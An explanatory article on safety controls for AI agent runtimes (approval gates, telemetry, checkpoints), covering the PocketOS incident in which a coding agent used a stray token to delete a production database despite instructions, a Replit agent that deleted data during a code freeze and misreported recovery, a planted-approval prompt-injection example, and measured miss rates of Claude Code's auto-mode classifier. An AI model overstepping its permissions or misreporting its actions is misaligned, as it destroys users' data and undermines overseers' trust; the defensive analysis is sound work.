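# Tool-approval gates, telemetry and checkpointing as requirements for AI agent runtimes in production

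## Agent runtimes and the three requirements

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by repeatedly having a language model choose an action, carrying it out, and giving the model the result. The model only produces text, so other software, called the agent runtime, has to read that text, perform operations such as sending an email, changing a database or refunding a customer, and return the results. The runtime also runs the agent's loop and holds the state of the task. Buyers, regulators and engineers ask three things of it: a check on each action before it happens (a tool-approval gate), a record of what the agent did (telemetry), and saved state from which an interrupted run can continue (checkpointing).

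### The agent loop

The developer of an agent gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, in the Claude documentation, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and the model decides when and how to call them, but "never runs anything on its own". The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function or service with given arguments.

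1. The runtime sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
2. The model answers with one or more tool calls.
3. The runtime runs each tool and collects the output.
4. The runtime sends a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's answer and the tool results.
5. The cycle repeats until the model answers without asking for a tool, or stops for another reason such as a length limit.

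A gate can act only between steps 2 and 3. For a few tools, the developer can't intervene there. For example, Anthropic's own servers execute web searches, and the application usually receives the request and its result together, too late to stop the search.

Saved state belongs to the runtime because of step 4. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resends the whole conversation with every request. The runtime, not the model, therefore keeps the run's history. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the history grows too long for the model's input, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, so the working conversation of a long run is not a complete record of it.

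Agents reach many external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a session. The sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) cites an analysis that found overbroad access common among MCP tools, and gives the example of a connector that opens an entire mailbox to an agent whose task concerns one thread.

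### Model, framework and runtime

The model chooses actions, the framework is the library a developer uses to write the agent, and the runtime executes the agent. Pathak's *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models* compares the framework to Django and the runtime to Linux: Django gives a web application its structure, while Linux controls whether the application runs, what resources it gets, and what happens when it crashes.

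Actual products don't fit these categories neatly. Harrison Chase, whose company LangChain maintains several of the best-known packages, calls LangChain a framework and LangGraph a runtime, because LangGraph supplies durable execution, persistence and support for human decisions. Yet Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, concedes that the lines are blurry and that LangGraph is probably both a runtime and a framework. He adds a third term, "harness", for a package that includes default prompts and ready-made tools. Bolin uses the same word for the software that runs Codex's loop. In the documentation of the network company Cloudflare, the harness makes the model calls and selects the tools, while the runtime hosts the agent and keeps it durable. Pathak's complaint that current frameworks lack a runtime layer is too broad, since LangChain 1.0 runs on LangGraph. For a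 buyer, the label matters less than which component executes the tool call, because that component can hold the call back.

### Before, during and after a call

A tool-approval gate allows, denies or pauses a tool call before it runs. The decision can come from a fixed rule, a model or a person. A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same request and involves no model. When a person decides, the gate is called a human approval. Some designs combine these, such as *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for software-engineering agents in which a fixed profile settles the requests it covers and a language model judges whether the rest are necessary and safe. Software catches the proposed call at the interception point and passes it to the policy decision point, the component that returns allow or deny.

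Telemetry covers the call itself and what follows. It is usually a trace, which is the record of one run. A trace consists of spans, each recording one timed operation, such as a model request or a tool call. A decision record adds who or what allowed or denied a call, under which policy and with which arguments. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run's state that lets a runtime pause for a minute or a week and resume, or recover from a crash without restarting the task.

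These ideas are older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three conditions: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. The second is now better known as complete mediation. He found that a commercial operating system of the day fell short on all three conditions, partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check. Human approval also has a forerunner in the "prescript", which the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as a rule to follow before access that creates an opportunity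 for human judgment.

Traces and spans come from the monitoring of large web services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google linked the work of thousands of machines on one request by giving every span in that request the same trace identifier. Dapper kept as few as one request in thousands and did not log the contents of calls by default. Both choices work well for finding slow servers but poorly for investigating a particular payment, which requires that payment's record, including the arguments. Checkpoints come from long computations. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) describes programs that periodically save their state to stable storage, so that a failed process restarts from the last saved state and loses less work.

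### A refund of 150 dollars

Suppose that an online shop runs a support agent with three tools: one looks up orders, one issues refunds and one sends email. The shop's policy lets the agent refund up to 100 dollars and requires a manager's approval above that. A customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for her 150 dollars back. The model first asks to look up the order. A fixed rule allows this, the runtime runs the lookup, and the result confirms the price and the delivery date. The model then proposes a second call, here in simplified form:

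```
{
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "A-2291", "amount": 150, "currency": "USD"}
}
```

No money has moved. The runtime passes the call to the gate, where the rule compares 150 with 100 and pauses the call until a manager decides. The runtime writes a decision record:

```
{
  "trace_id": "run-5512",
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "A-2291", "amount": 150, "currency": "USD"},
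  "policy": "refund-limits, version 3",
  "decision": "pause for manager",
  "decided_by": "fixed rule: amount above 100 USD",
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z"
}
```

The runtime also saves a checkpoint containing the conversation so far, the result of the order lookup, the pending call with its exact arguments, and an idempotency key. This key is an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The process can now shut down. Three hours later, the manager approves the refund. The runtime loads the checkpoint, adds the manager's name and decision to the record, and sends the refund request with the saved arguments. It returns the payment service's confirmation to the model as the tool's result, and the model writes to the customer.

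If the manager had refused, the runtime would have had to return the refusal to the model in place of a result. Otherwise the agent might have told the customer that her money was on its way. *Kairos* (2026), a system that holds an agent's outgoing effects until a monitor has judged them, also returns refusals so that the agent does not continue as if the effect had taken place.

### What each leaves undone

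A gate controls only the calls that reach it, and only as they appear there. *Kairos* points out that a monitor at the point where the runtime dispatches tools receives the actions that the agent declares, and that a declared action such as "run this script" can contain others. *AgentBouncer* therefore checks the system calls that a tool makes while it runs, and *Kairos* places its monitor at the boundary through which all input and output passes. Monitoring at these lower levels catches actions that the agent didn't declare, but it doesn't show where a request came from or what the user intended, which often determines whether an effect is legitimate. *Kairos* acknowledges that a monitor that can only allow or refuse must err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

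Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Tallam's example is an agent that reads a confidential document and then writes to an outside address, with permission for both. The refund agent has a simpler version of this problem. With a 100-dollar limit, the gate would allow two 75-dollar refunds on the same order unless it keeps a running total.

The formally verified core of *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not check whether the human reviewer judged correctly. This gap matters because people approve most of the prompts that software shows them.

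A pause for approval may not stop the run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks with small programs that involved no model. It counted an action as executed once the tool could no longer revoke its outside effect, as when a payment request goes through. In all five frameworks that offered approval before execution, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a second action in the same step went ahead while the first was waiting. In the shop example, an email confirming the refund would go out while the manager was still reading the request. Live models driving unmodified frameworks produced the fault in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural benchmark tasks, the models issued their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear, so ordinary testing may well miss it. Gates have also failed in production.

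Telemetry does not prevent an agent's mistakes by itself. The software vendor Red Hat, which sells tracing tools, describes a support agent that opened 43 duplicate tickets overnight because it kept retrying after the first request succeeded but the response timed out. Red Hat argues that a trace would have shown the loop within minutes, which is plausible, but a person or program would still have had to watch the trace and intervene. The same agent told a customer that the refund period was 90 days when it was 30, and the company honoured a 280-dollar return. A trace would have recorded that statement without marking it as false.

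Checkpoints restore the runtime's state but not the outside world's. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which cannot take back money it has dispensed. If the shop's server crashes after the payment service has accepted the refund but before the runtime has saved the confirmation, the latest checkpoint still shows the refund as pending, and a plain restart pays the customer twice. The idempotency key is meant to prevent this. Some frameworks make the problem more likely because they resume by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning. Khan confirmed that in LangGraph an action placed before the pause runs twice as a result, while three other frameworks kept the completed work.

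### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

The shop could write into the agent's instructions that it must never refund more than 100 dollars without asking a manager. This rule would become part of the model's input, and it would often work. But nothing in the loop checks calls against the rule, so if the model proposes such a refund anyway, step 3 runs it.

The 2026 study *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* tested agents without giving them facts they needed to comply with organisational rules. Putting the rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 286 of 300 to 122 of 300, which still left violations in about two-fifths of those cases. However, a gate without the missing facts would have had the same difficulty applying the rules.

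*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates, offers a more direct comparison. Among retail customer-service runs that the benchmark scored as successes, 52 of 239 broke the policy without the gate, compared with 11 of 229 with it. A gate could prevent violations by blocking everything, so *NOMOS* also measured the share of all runs that completed the task without a violation. With the gate, this share rose from 41.0 to 47.8 per cent in retail tasks and from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent in airline tasks.

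Prompt injection, text planted in what an agent reads to redirect what it does, makes instructions even less reliable. The customer's message might include a line, made to look like a note from the shop's finance department, stating that a manager has already approved all refunds for this order. The model receives both the shop's rule and the planted line as text, and it may follow the wrong one. A gate outside the model enforces the rule whichever one the model follows. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitored agent keeps to its contract however the model behaves, provided the monitor intercepts every effect and reads it correctly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes permission depend on the history behind an action, including which approvals it rests on, so a planted claim of approval would not count as an approval. Because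 a gate only blocks actions that break the rules, an injected instruction can still produce an undeserved refund of 99 dollars, which the shop's rule permits.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

A gate sometimes cannot get a decision because the policy service is down or the manager has gone home. A fail-open gate then lets the call proceed, while a fail-closed gate refuses it. Tallam's architecture is fail-closed, so no action goes ahead until every applicable control has positively confirmed it. He derives this choice from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. People notice wrongly refused calls sooner than wrongly allowed ones, since a customer whose refund does not arrive will complain, but an unchecked refund looks like any other. However, failing closed means an outage in the policy service also stops customer support, so a shop might reasonably let order lookups fail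 open while refunds fail closed. The shop also has to set a time after which an unanswered approval request counts as refused, because Khan's definition of a sound pause requires that nothing happen before the decision but deliberately does not require that a decision ever come.

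## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers used, while working on another task. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Almost everything known about the event comes from two parties with a stake in who is blamed. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames Cursor and, more heavily, Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives that company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events.

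1. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage on which a service keeps its data.
3. It looked for an API token, a string that proves to a service that the caller has permission to act, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains.
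4. It ran a shell command that sent Railway's API one request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier.
5. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared with it. Crane gives the time as nine seconds.

### The date and the recovered data

Crane's account, posted on Saturday 25 April, places the deletion on Friday 24 April. In it he wrote "yesterday afternoon", referred to a Friday afternoon, and called 23 April the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives 24 April. Some reports put the deletion on Saturday, including ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), which calls Sunday "the day after".

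Reports of how much data PocketOS recovered conflict mostly because they describe different days. On Saturday Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. The company was running on that backup, and he was helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describes that stage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention a recovery. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC that this took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the recovery time as two days, which is roughly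 correct if measured from the deletion.

The three months of bookings were recovered, but it is less certain whether data from the last hours before the deletion was. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", while PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) refers to "a more recent backup". Neither Crane's post nor Railway's gives how up to date the restored copy was.

### What a gate would have had to go on

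Neither account gives Cursor's approval mode. The command may have run with no gate, under a rule that allowed it, or after someone clicked "approve", so the incident is poor evidence that gates fail. It is better evidence that instructions can fail. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, and the agent afterwards quoted a system rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so a fixed rule with the same wording would have allowed the deletion.

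A check at the shell would have received the whole command, including the word `volumeDelete` and a long identifier. A rule that pauses every outgoing request from the shell would have caught it, as would a rule against that word, if someone had thought to add one. But the identifier did not show that the volume was in production. If the agent really took it for a staging volume, it would have repeated the mistake in its explanation to a human approver, and an approver who did not look the volume up might well have agreed. A classifier, a model that screens commands before they run, would not have had this information either. It would probably have been better to intervene earlier, when the agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task. A gate on file access could have stopped that without any knowledge of Railway.

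Railway's API design makes it hard to block only deletions on the network path. The API uses GraphQL, a query language in which harmless lookups and deletions go to the same address and differ only in the body of the request, which is encrypted in transit. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic could have read little more than the name of Railway's server, so it could have blocked either all of the agent's requests to Railway or none of them. Blocking them all might have been acceptable for a task in staging. A proxy that decrypts traffic could have read the same text as the check at the shell, and would still have had that text if the agent had hidden the request inside a script.

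Only Railway's API could connect the identifier to a production volume, but it had no information about the call's purpose. Abdelwahab explains that the API executed the request as it would have executed one from a command-line tool or an automated deployment script. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, fails that test because an agent can type a name. His other examples, a text message or an email, are stronger, provided that the agent cannot read the mailbox. Any such step would also halt the scripts that customers run unattended.

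Railway chose a delay instead. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could undo the deletion, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) extended the same period to API deletions, which had been irreversible. Unlike an approval gate, the delay still lets the call go ahead.

### The agent's confession and a record

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced what he calls a confession. In it the agent "admits" that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. This is weaker evidence than Crane suggests when he presents it as the agent "on the record", because the model wrote the text after the event, in answer to a question that already presumed a fault. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such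 systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. Futurism calls Crane's account "not wholly reliable" because it relies so heavily on the model's self-diagnosis.

A trace would have settled several of these points without questioning the model. It would list the files the agent opened, in order, including the one with the token. It would also show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it and whether it opened the documentation. The start and end times would show whether the nine seconds cover only the API call or also the search for a token. A decision record would show whether Cursor asked for approval and who or what gave it, which both accounts leave open.

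The trace would need to record the arguments of each call, which here included a working token. The runtime would have to mask the token, or the trace would become another file where an agent could find it. Even a complete trace could not confirm that the agent "guessed", because that is a claim about why it acted. The closest evidence would be any reasoning the model wrote before the call, if the runtime kept it.

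An agent's account can also be wrong about plain facts. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, Railway customer danniel-porto (2026) reported that Railway's own agent had erased a volume and said so in the chat. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the removal's status as "Discarded", meaning it had never taken effect.

In the best-known earlier case, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported in July 2025 that Replit's coding agent had deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. This case went wrong in the opposite direction, because the agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data and he found that it could. Like the safety rules in Crane's project, the freeze was an instruction, and it did not stop the agent.

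### Why a checkpoint would not have helped

A checkpoint of the Cursor run would not have contained the volume, which was on Railway's servers, so PocketOS needed a backup of the data itself. Resuming from a checkpoint made just before the deletion would have returned the agent to the same credential mismatch, with the same token on the disk and a history in which the volume still existed. The checkpoint would have been useful only with a gate that held the pending call while Crane found out which volume the identifier referred to.

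### Narrower credentials and separate backups

Two controls outside the agent runtime would have limited the damage whatever the agent did. One is credential scope, the set of actions and resources that a token permits. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for a single environment within a project, so Crane is partly wrong to write that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource and that every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab states that the token in this incident covered the whole account, the broadest kind, though he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Three months earlier, Railway (2026) had written that customers who made tokens for outside platforms had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

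A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion, but it might not have worked for the custom domains Crane needed it for, which presumably belonged to production. The documentation describes no ordinary token that can change domains in an environment but cannot delete volumes there. OAuth, which lets users grant chosen permissions to an outside application, is the only option that comes close. Crane's complaint about the lack of limits by operation is therefore largely correct.

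Other services have begun to set limits specifically for agents. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a limit on what an agent may do for a user of its data platform. The limit applies only when an agent is active and never adds to the user's own privileges. To apply such a limit, a service must be able to detect that an agent is active. Railway's API received the token in an ordinary web request that did not identify the sender as an agent.

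Information Age reports that Crane told critics who thought he had given the agent too much access, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Elsewhere he accepted that keeping a production key on the computer was PocketOS's mistake. Whether access is given or found hardly matters when an agent can read the disk and run commands. These abilities also limit what safer tools can achieve. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue". But an agent with a shell and a stray token can bypass the server, much as this one bypassed the dashboard's protections.

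The other control is a backup stored apart from the data. It would have limited the loss to data added since the last copy, though it would not have prevented the deletion or the outage. Railway had already documented that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and long before the incident a customer, tlonny, had asked for a way around this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Railway also kept offsite "disaster backups" for events such as the failure of a data centre, and Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He does not specify which copy restored PocketOS.

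Customers could hardly have relied on those offsite copies. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume through the same `volumeDelete` request, and asked whether Railway had any snapshot of its own. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

Customers still need separate copies despite the 48-hour delay. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from after the incident, warns that only offsite copies made by the customer survive the deletion of a project or volume. It recommends practising a restore and recording how long it took and how old the copy was; PocketOS's copy was three months old that Saturday.

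### Two reports and no rate

The PocketOS and Replit cases show that agents can destroy production data despite instructions, and how this happens, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require counting every run in which an agent had the means to delete live data, including those in which nothing happened. People also choose which events to report. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while an agent that stops to ask, or a deletion that somebody reverses within a minute, rarely gets news coverage.

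Counting news items does not help either, because one event produces many. Gadget Review's *'I Violated Every Principle'* refers to "similar incidents at Replit and SaaStr", which were the same incident. Later self-reports have the same limits. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) relays one about an agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Such reports make it harder to dismiss the first two as flukes, but they still lack a count of uneventful runs. Surveys measure other things, such as expectations. In one by the security company Rubrik, cited by Information Age, 86 per cent of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year.

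A deletion rate for agents would also need to be compared with the rate for people. The customer antjanlaban reported personally deleting a production volume while trying to repair a failed deployment, and the report drew one reply on a support forum.

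## Permission prompts and their automatic replacement in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required a person to approve each command. During 2026 Anthropic gave most of that work to a second model, in a setting called auto mode, and published how often dangerous commands get past each kind of check. By those figures, the model does far better than people who click through prompts, although outside researchers got much worse results from it on ambiguous tasks. The figures don't measure how often agents cause damage like the PocketOS deletion, which nobody has counted.

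### Asking before each command

Claude Code originally stopped before it ran a command or changed a file, showed the user the proposed action, and waited for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts and that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. By August the company put the approval rate at 97 per cent.

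The ways users avoided permission prompts are better evidence of inattention than a high approval rate, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node command, which is close to approving everything, because a Python script can delete files or call a web service as easily as the shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

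The independent study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed a command such as `python3 setup.py` with no indication of what the script would do, so paying more attention would not have helped the user much. Reports of harm leave out the occasions when a prompt prevented it, so these counts show how approval fails but not how often.

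Requesting approval more often can make a gate less safe if the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result by modelling a reviewer who tires with each request, but it did not test real reviewers.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode keeps the gate but changes who decides. Each tool call goes through three steps, and the first that applies settles it.

1. Claude Code applies the user's own allow and deny rules, and lets through built-in tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches. These are fixed rules. When auto mode starts, it suspends allow rules broad enough to cover any shell or Python command, since they would let the most dangerous calls skip the later check.
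2. It allows edits to files inside the project directory. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can review such edits through version control, and that routine coding should not wait for a second model.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, a separate model. This includes shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, outputs a single token, either "block" or "allow". If it outputs "block", a slower stage reasons about the same input before deciding. Most calls pass the filter, so the slower stage rarely runs. The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, along with narrow exceptions. They also specify that the user's request determines what the agent may do, and that anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until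 the user approves it.

The exemption for project files mattered in the first outside test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance requests, such as clearing out stale jobs. The project directory held the files that listed the jobs, services and stored objects, and when the agent could not find the expected command, it often edited those files directly. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits of this kind, and none of those edits reached the classifier. Fifty-one of them affected things the user had not authorised. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code, but less so for a file that another program uses as its live list of jobs.

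Anthropic has since narrowed the exemption somewhat. According to its current *permission modes* documentation, edits to a set of protected files, including shell start-up scripts and Claude Code's own settings, no longer pass automatically. The set does not include a project's own state files.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results. Anthropic withholds the prose so that the agent cannot cause a bad decision by, for instance, claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. In the PocketOS case, the classifier would not have received any mistaken claim by the agent that the volume belonged to staging.

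Prompt injection enters through tool results, so removing them keeps planted text away from the classifier. The agent still reads that text, but a separate probe scans it first and attaches a warning if it looks like an attack. When Anthropic tried adding the prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, it did worse on its test cases. It had the fewest misses when given only tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

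As a result, the classifier often cannot check where an argument came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Since March, Anthropic has restored a little context by giving the classifier the project's standing instructions and, before a command that might discard uncommitted work, the state of the repository.

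The current block list also has a rule that closely fits the PocketOS deletion. It blocks deleting a resource that holds data if Claude did not create it in the session and the user did not name it. Applying this rule does not require knowing whether a volume is in production. However, PocketOS's agent ran in Cursor, so nobody knows whether the classifier would have applied the rule correctly.

### After a block

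When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal as the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change either limit.

A false alarm does little harm under this arrangement, because the agent usually just tries something else. But the agent also gets several attempts, and the classifier does not always give the same answer. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's classifier approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 unauthorised actions in three runs.

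In March, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. Now the agent continues, but the blocked action does not run. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the call, so the gate is fail-closed. Yang and colleagues found a side effect of this policy when they used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker. The model refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats refusals as blocks. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, while wrongly blocked actions in a separate set of 224 rose from 23 to 134.

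### The March 2026 results

The false-negative rate, or miss rate, of such a gate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic measured both rates on three sets of tool calls.

| Set of tool calls | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
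| 52 real "overeager" actions | dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. The reasoning stage cut false alarms from about 8.5% of calls to about 0.4%. But it also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so misses rose on both of the other sets.

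The classifier missed nine of the 52 actions, or 17 per cent. If the 52 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate (Wilson's method) would run from about 9 to 30 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Anthropic drew the cases only from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, which tends to lower the measured miss rate. The estimate for synthetic leaks is more precise, with an interval of roughly 4 to 7 per cent, but it covers only attempts that Anthropic generated.

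These rates don't give the probability that a session ends in damage, which also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Counting blocks doesn't show how many were justified. With false alarms on 0.4 per cent of calls, about a tenth of 26-call sessions would contain a block even if the agent never did anything wrong. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce a similar share.

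### Why most misses concern consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" is asking for a tidier pull request (a proposed code change). One way to do that is a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but the user has not mentioned one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

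Ji and colleagues built their test around this weakness, placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of unauthorised actions overall. Of the 91 unauthorised actions that the classifier checked, it missed 64 (70 per cent), and it blocked 32 per cent of the legitimate ones. The researchers caution that these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, which comes from ordinary work.

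In November 2026, Yang and colleagues used the same tasks with a newer version to investigate why the checkers failed. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The equivalent checker in Codex approved 78 of 84 unauthorised actions. Across three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned, such as a rule that only one person's files should be removed. A careful human who read the same material could not have known the rule either.

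The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent might touch. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67 to 8 per cent and its rate of wrongful blocks from 42 to 2 per cent. The sentence also changed what the agents attempted, and none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 fresh runs. This is strong evidence that missing instructions caused most of the errors. However, users will write worse sentences than these, which were all complete and correct because the researchers derived them from the answer key.

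Anthropic hides tool results to protect against planted text, but this increases missed violations most when users have stated their limits. In a common test procedure that excluded those results, models missed 60 per cent of unauthorised job cancellations even when the rules were explicit, because they could not tell from a job number who owned the job. With the results included, they missed 4 per cent. Before the rules were made explicit, extra information of this kind had not reduced misses overall.

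According to Claude Code's current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier should enforce them. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long history. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

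A user who requests a command has not consented to effects they did not know about. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database migration also dropped three tables. The paper's own system, which first runs a command in a sandbox and judges the changes it makes, blocked both commands.

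### The study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared how it and people handled dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who believed they were joining a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

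The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, which means that both blocked the same 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

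Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and 110 would have passed both. People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked, so the two checks seem to share some weaknesses. The combined total assumes that people would behave the same way if the classifier screened the commands first. They might read more carefully if prompts were rare, or less carefully if they trusted the screening.

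Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in coding agents so far. But fatigue explains only part of why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83 per cent of them even early in a session. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster from the start.

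### How well the evidence holds up

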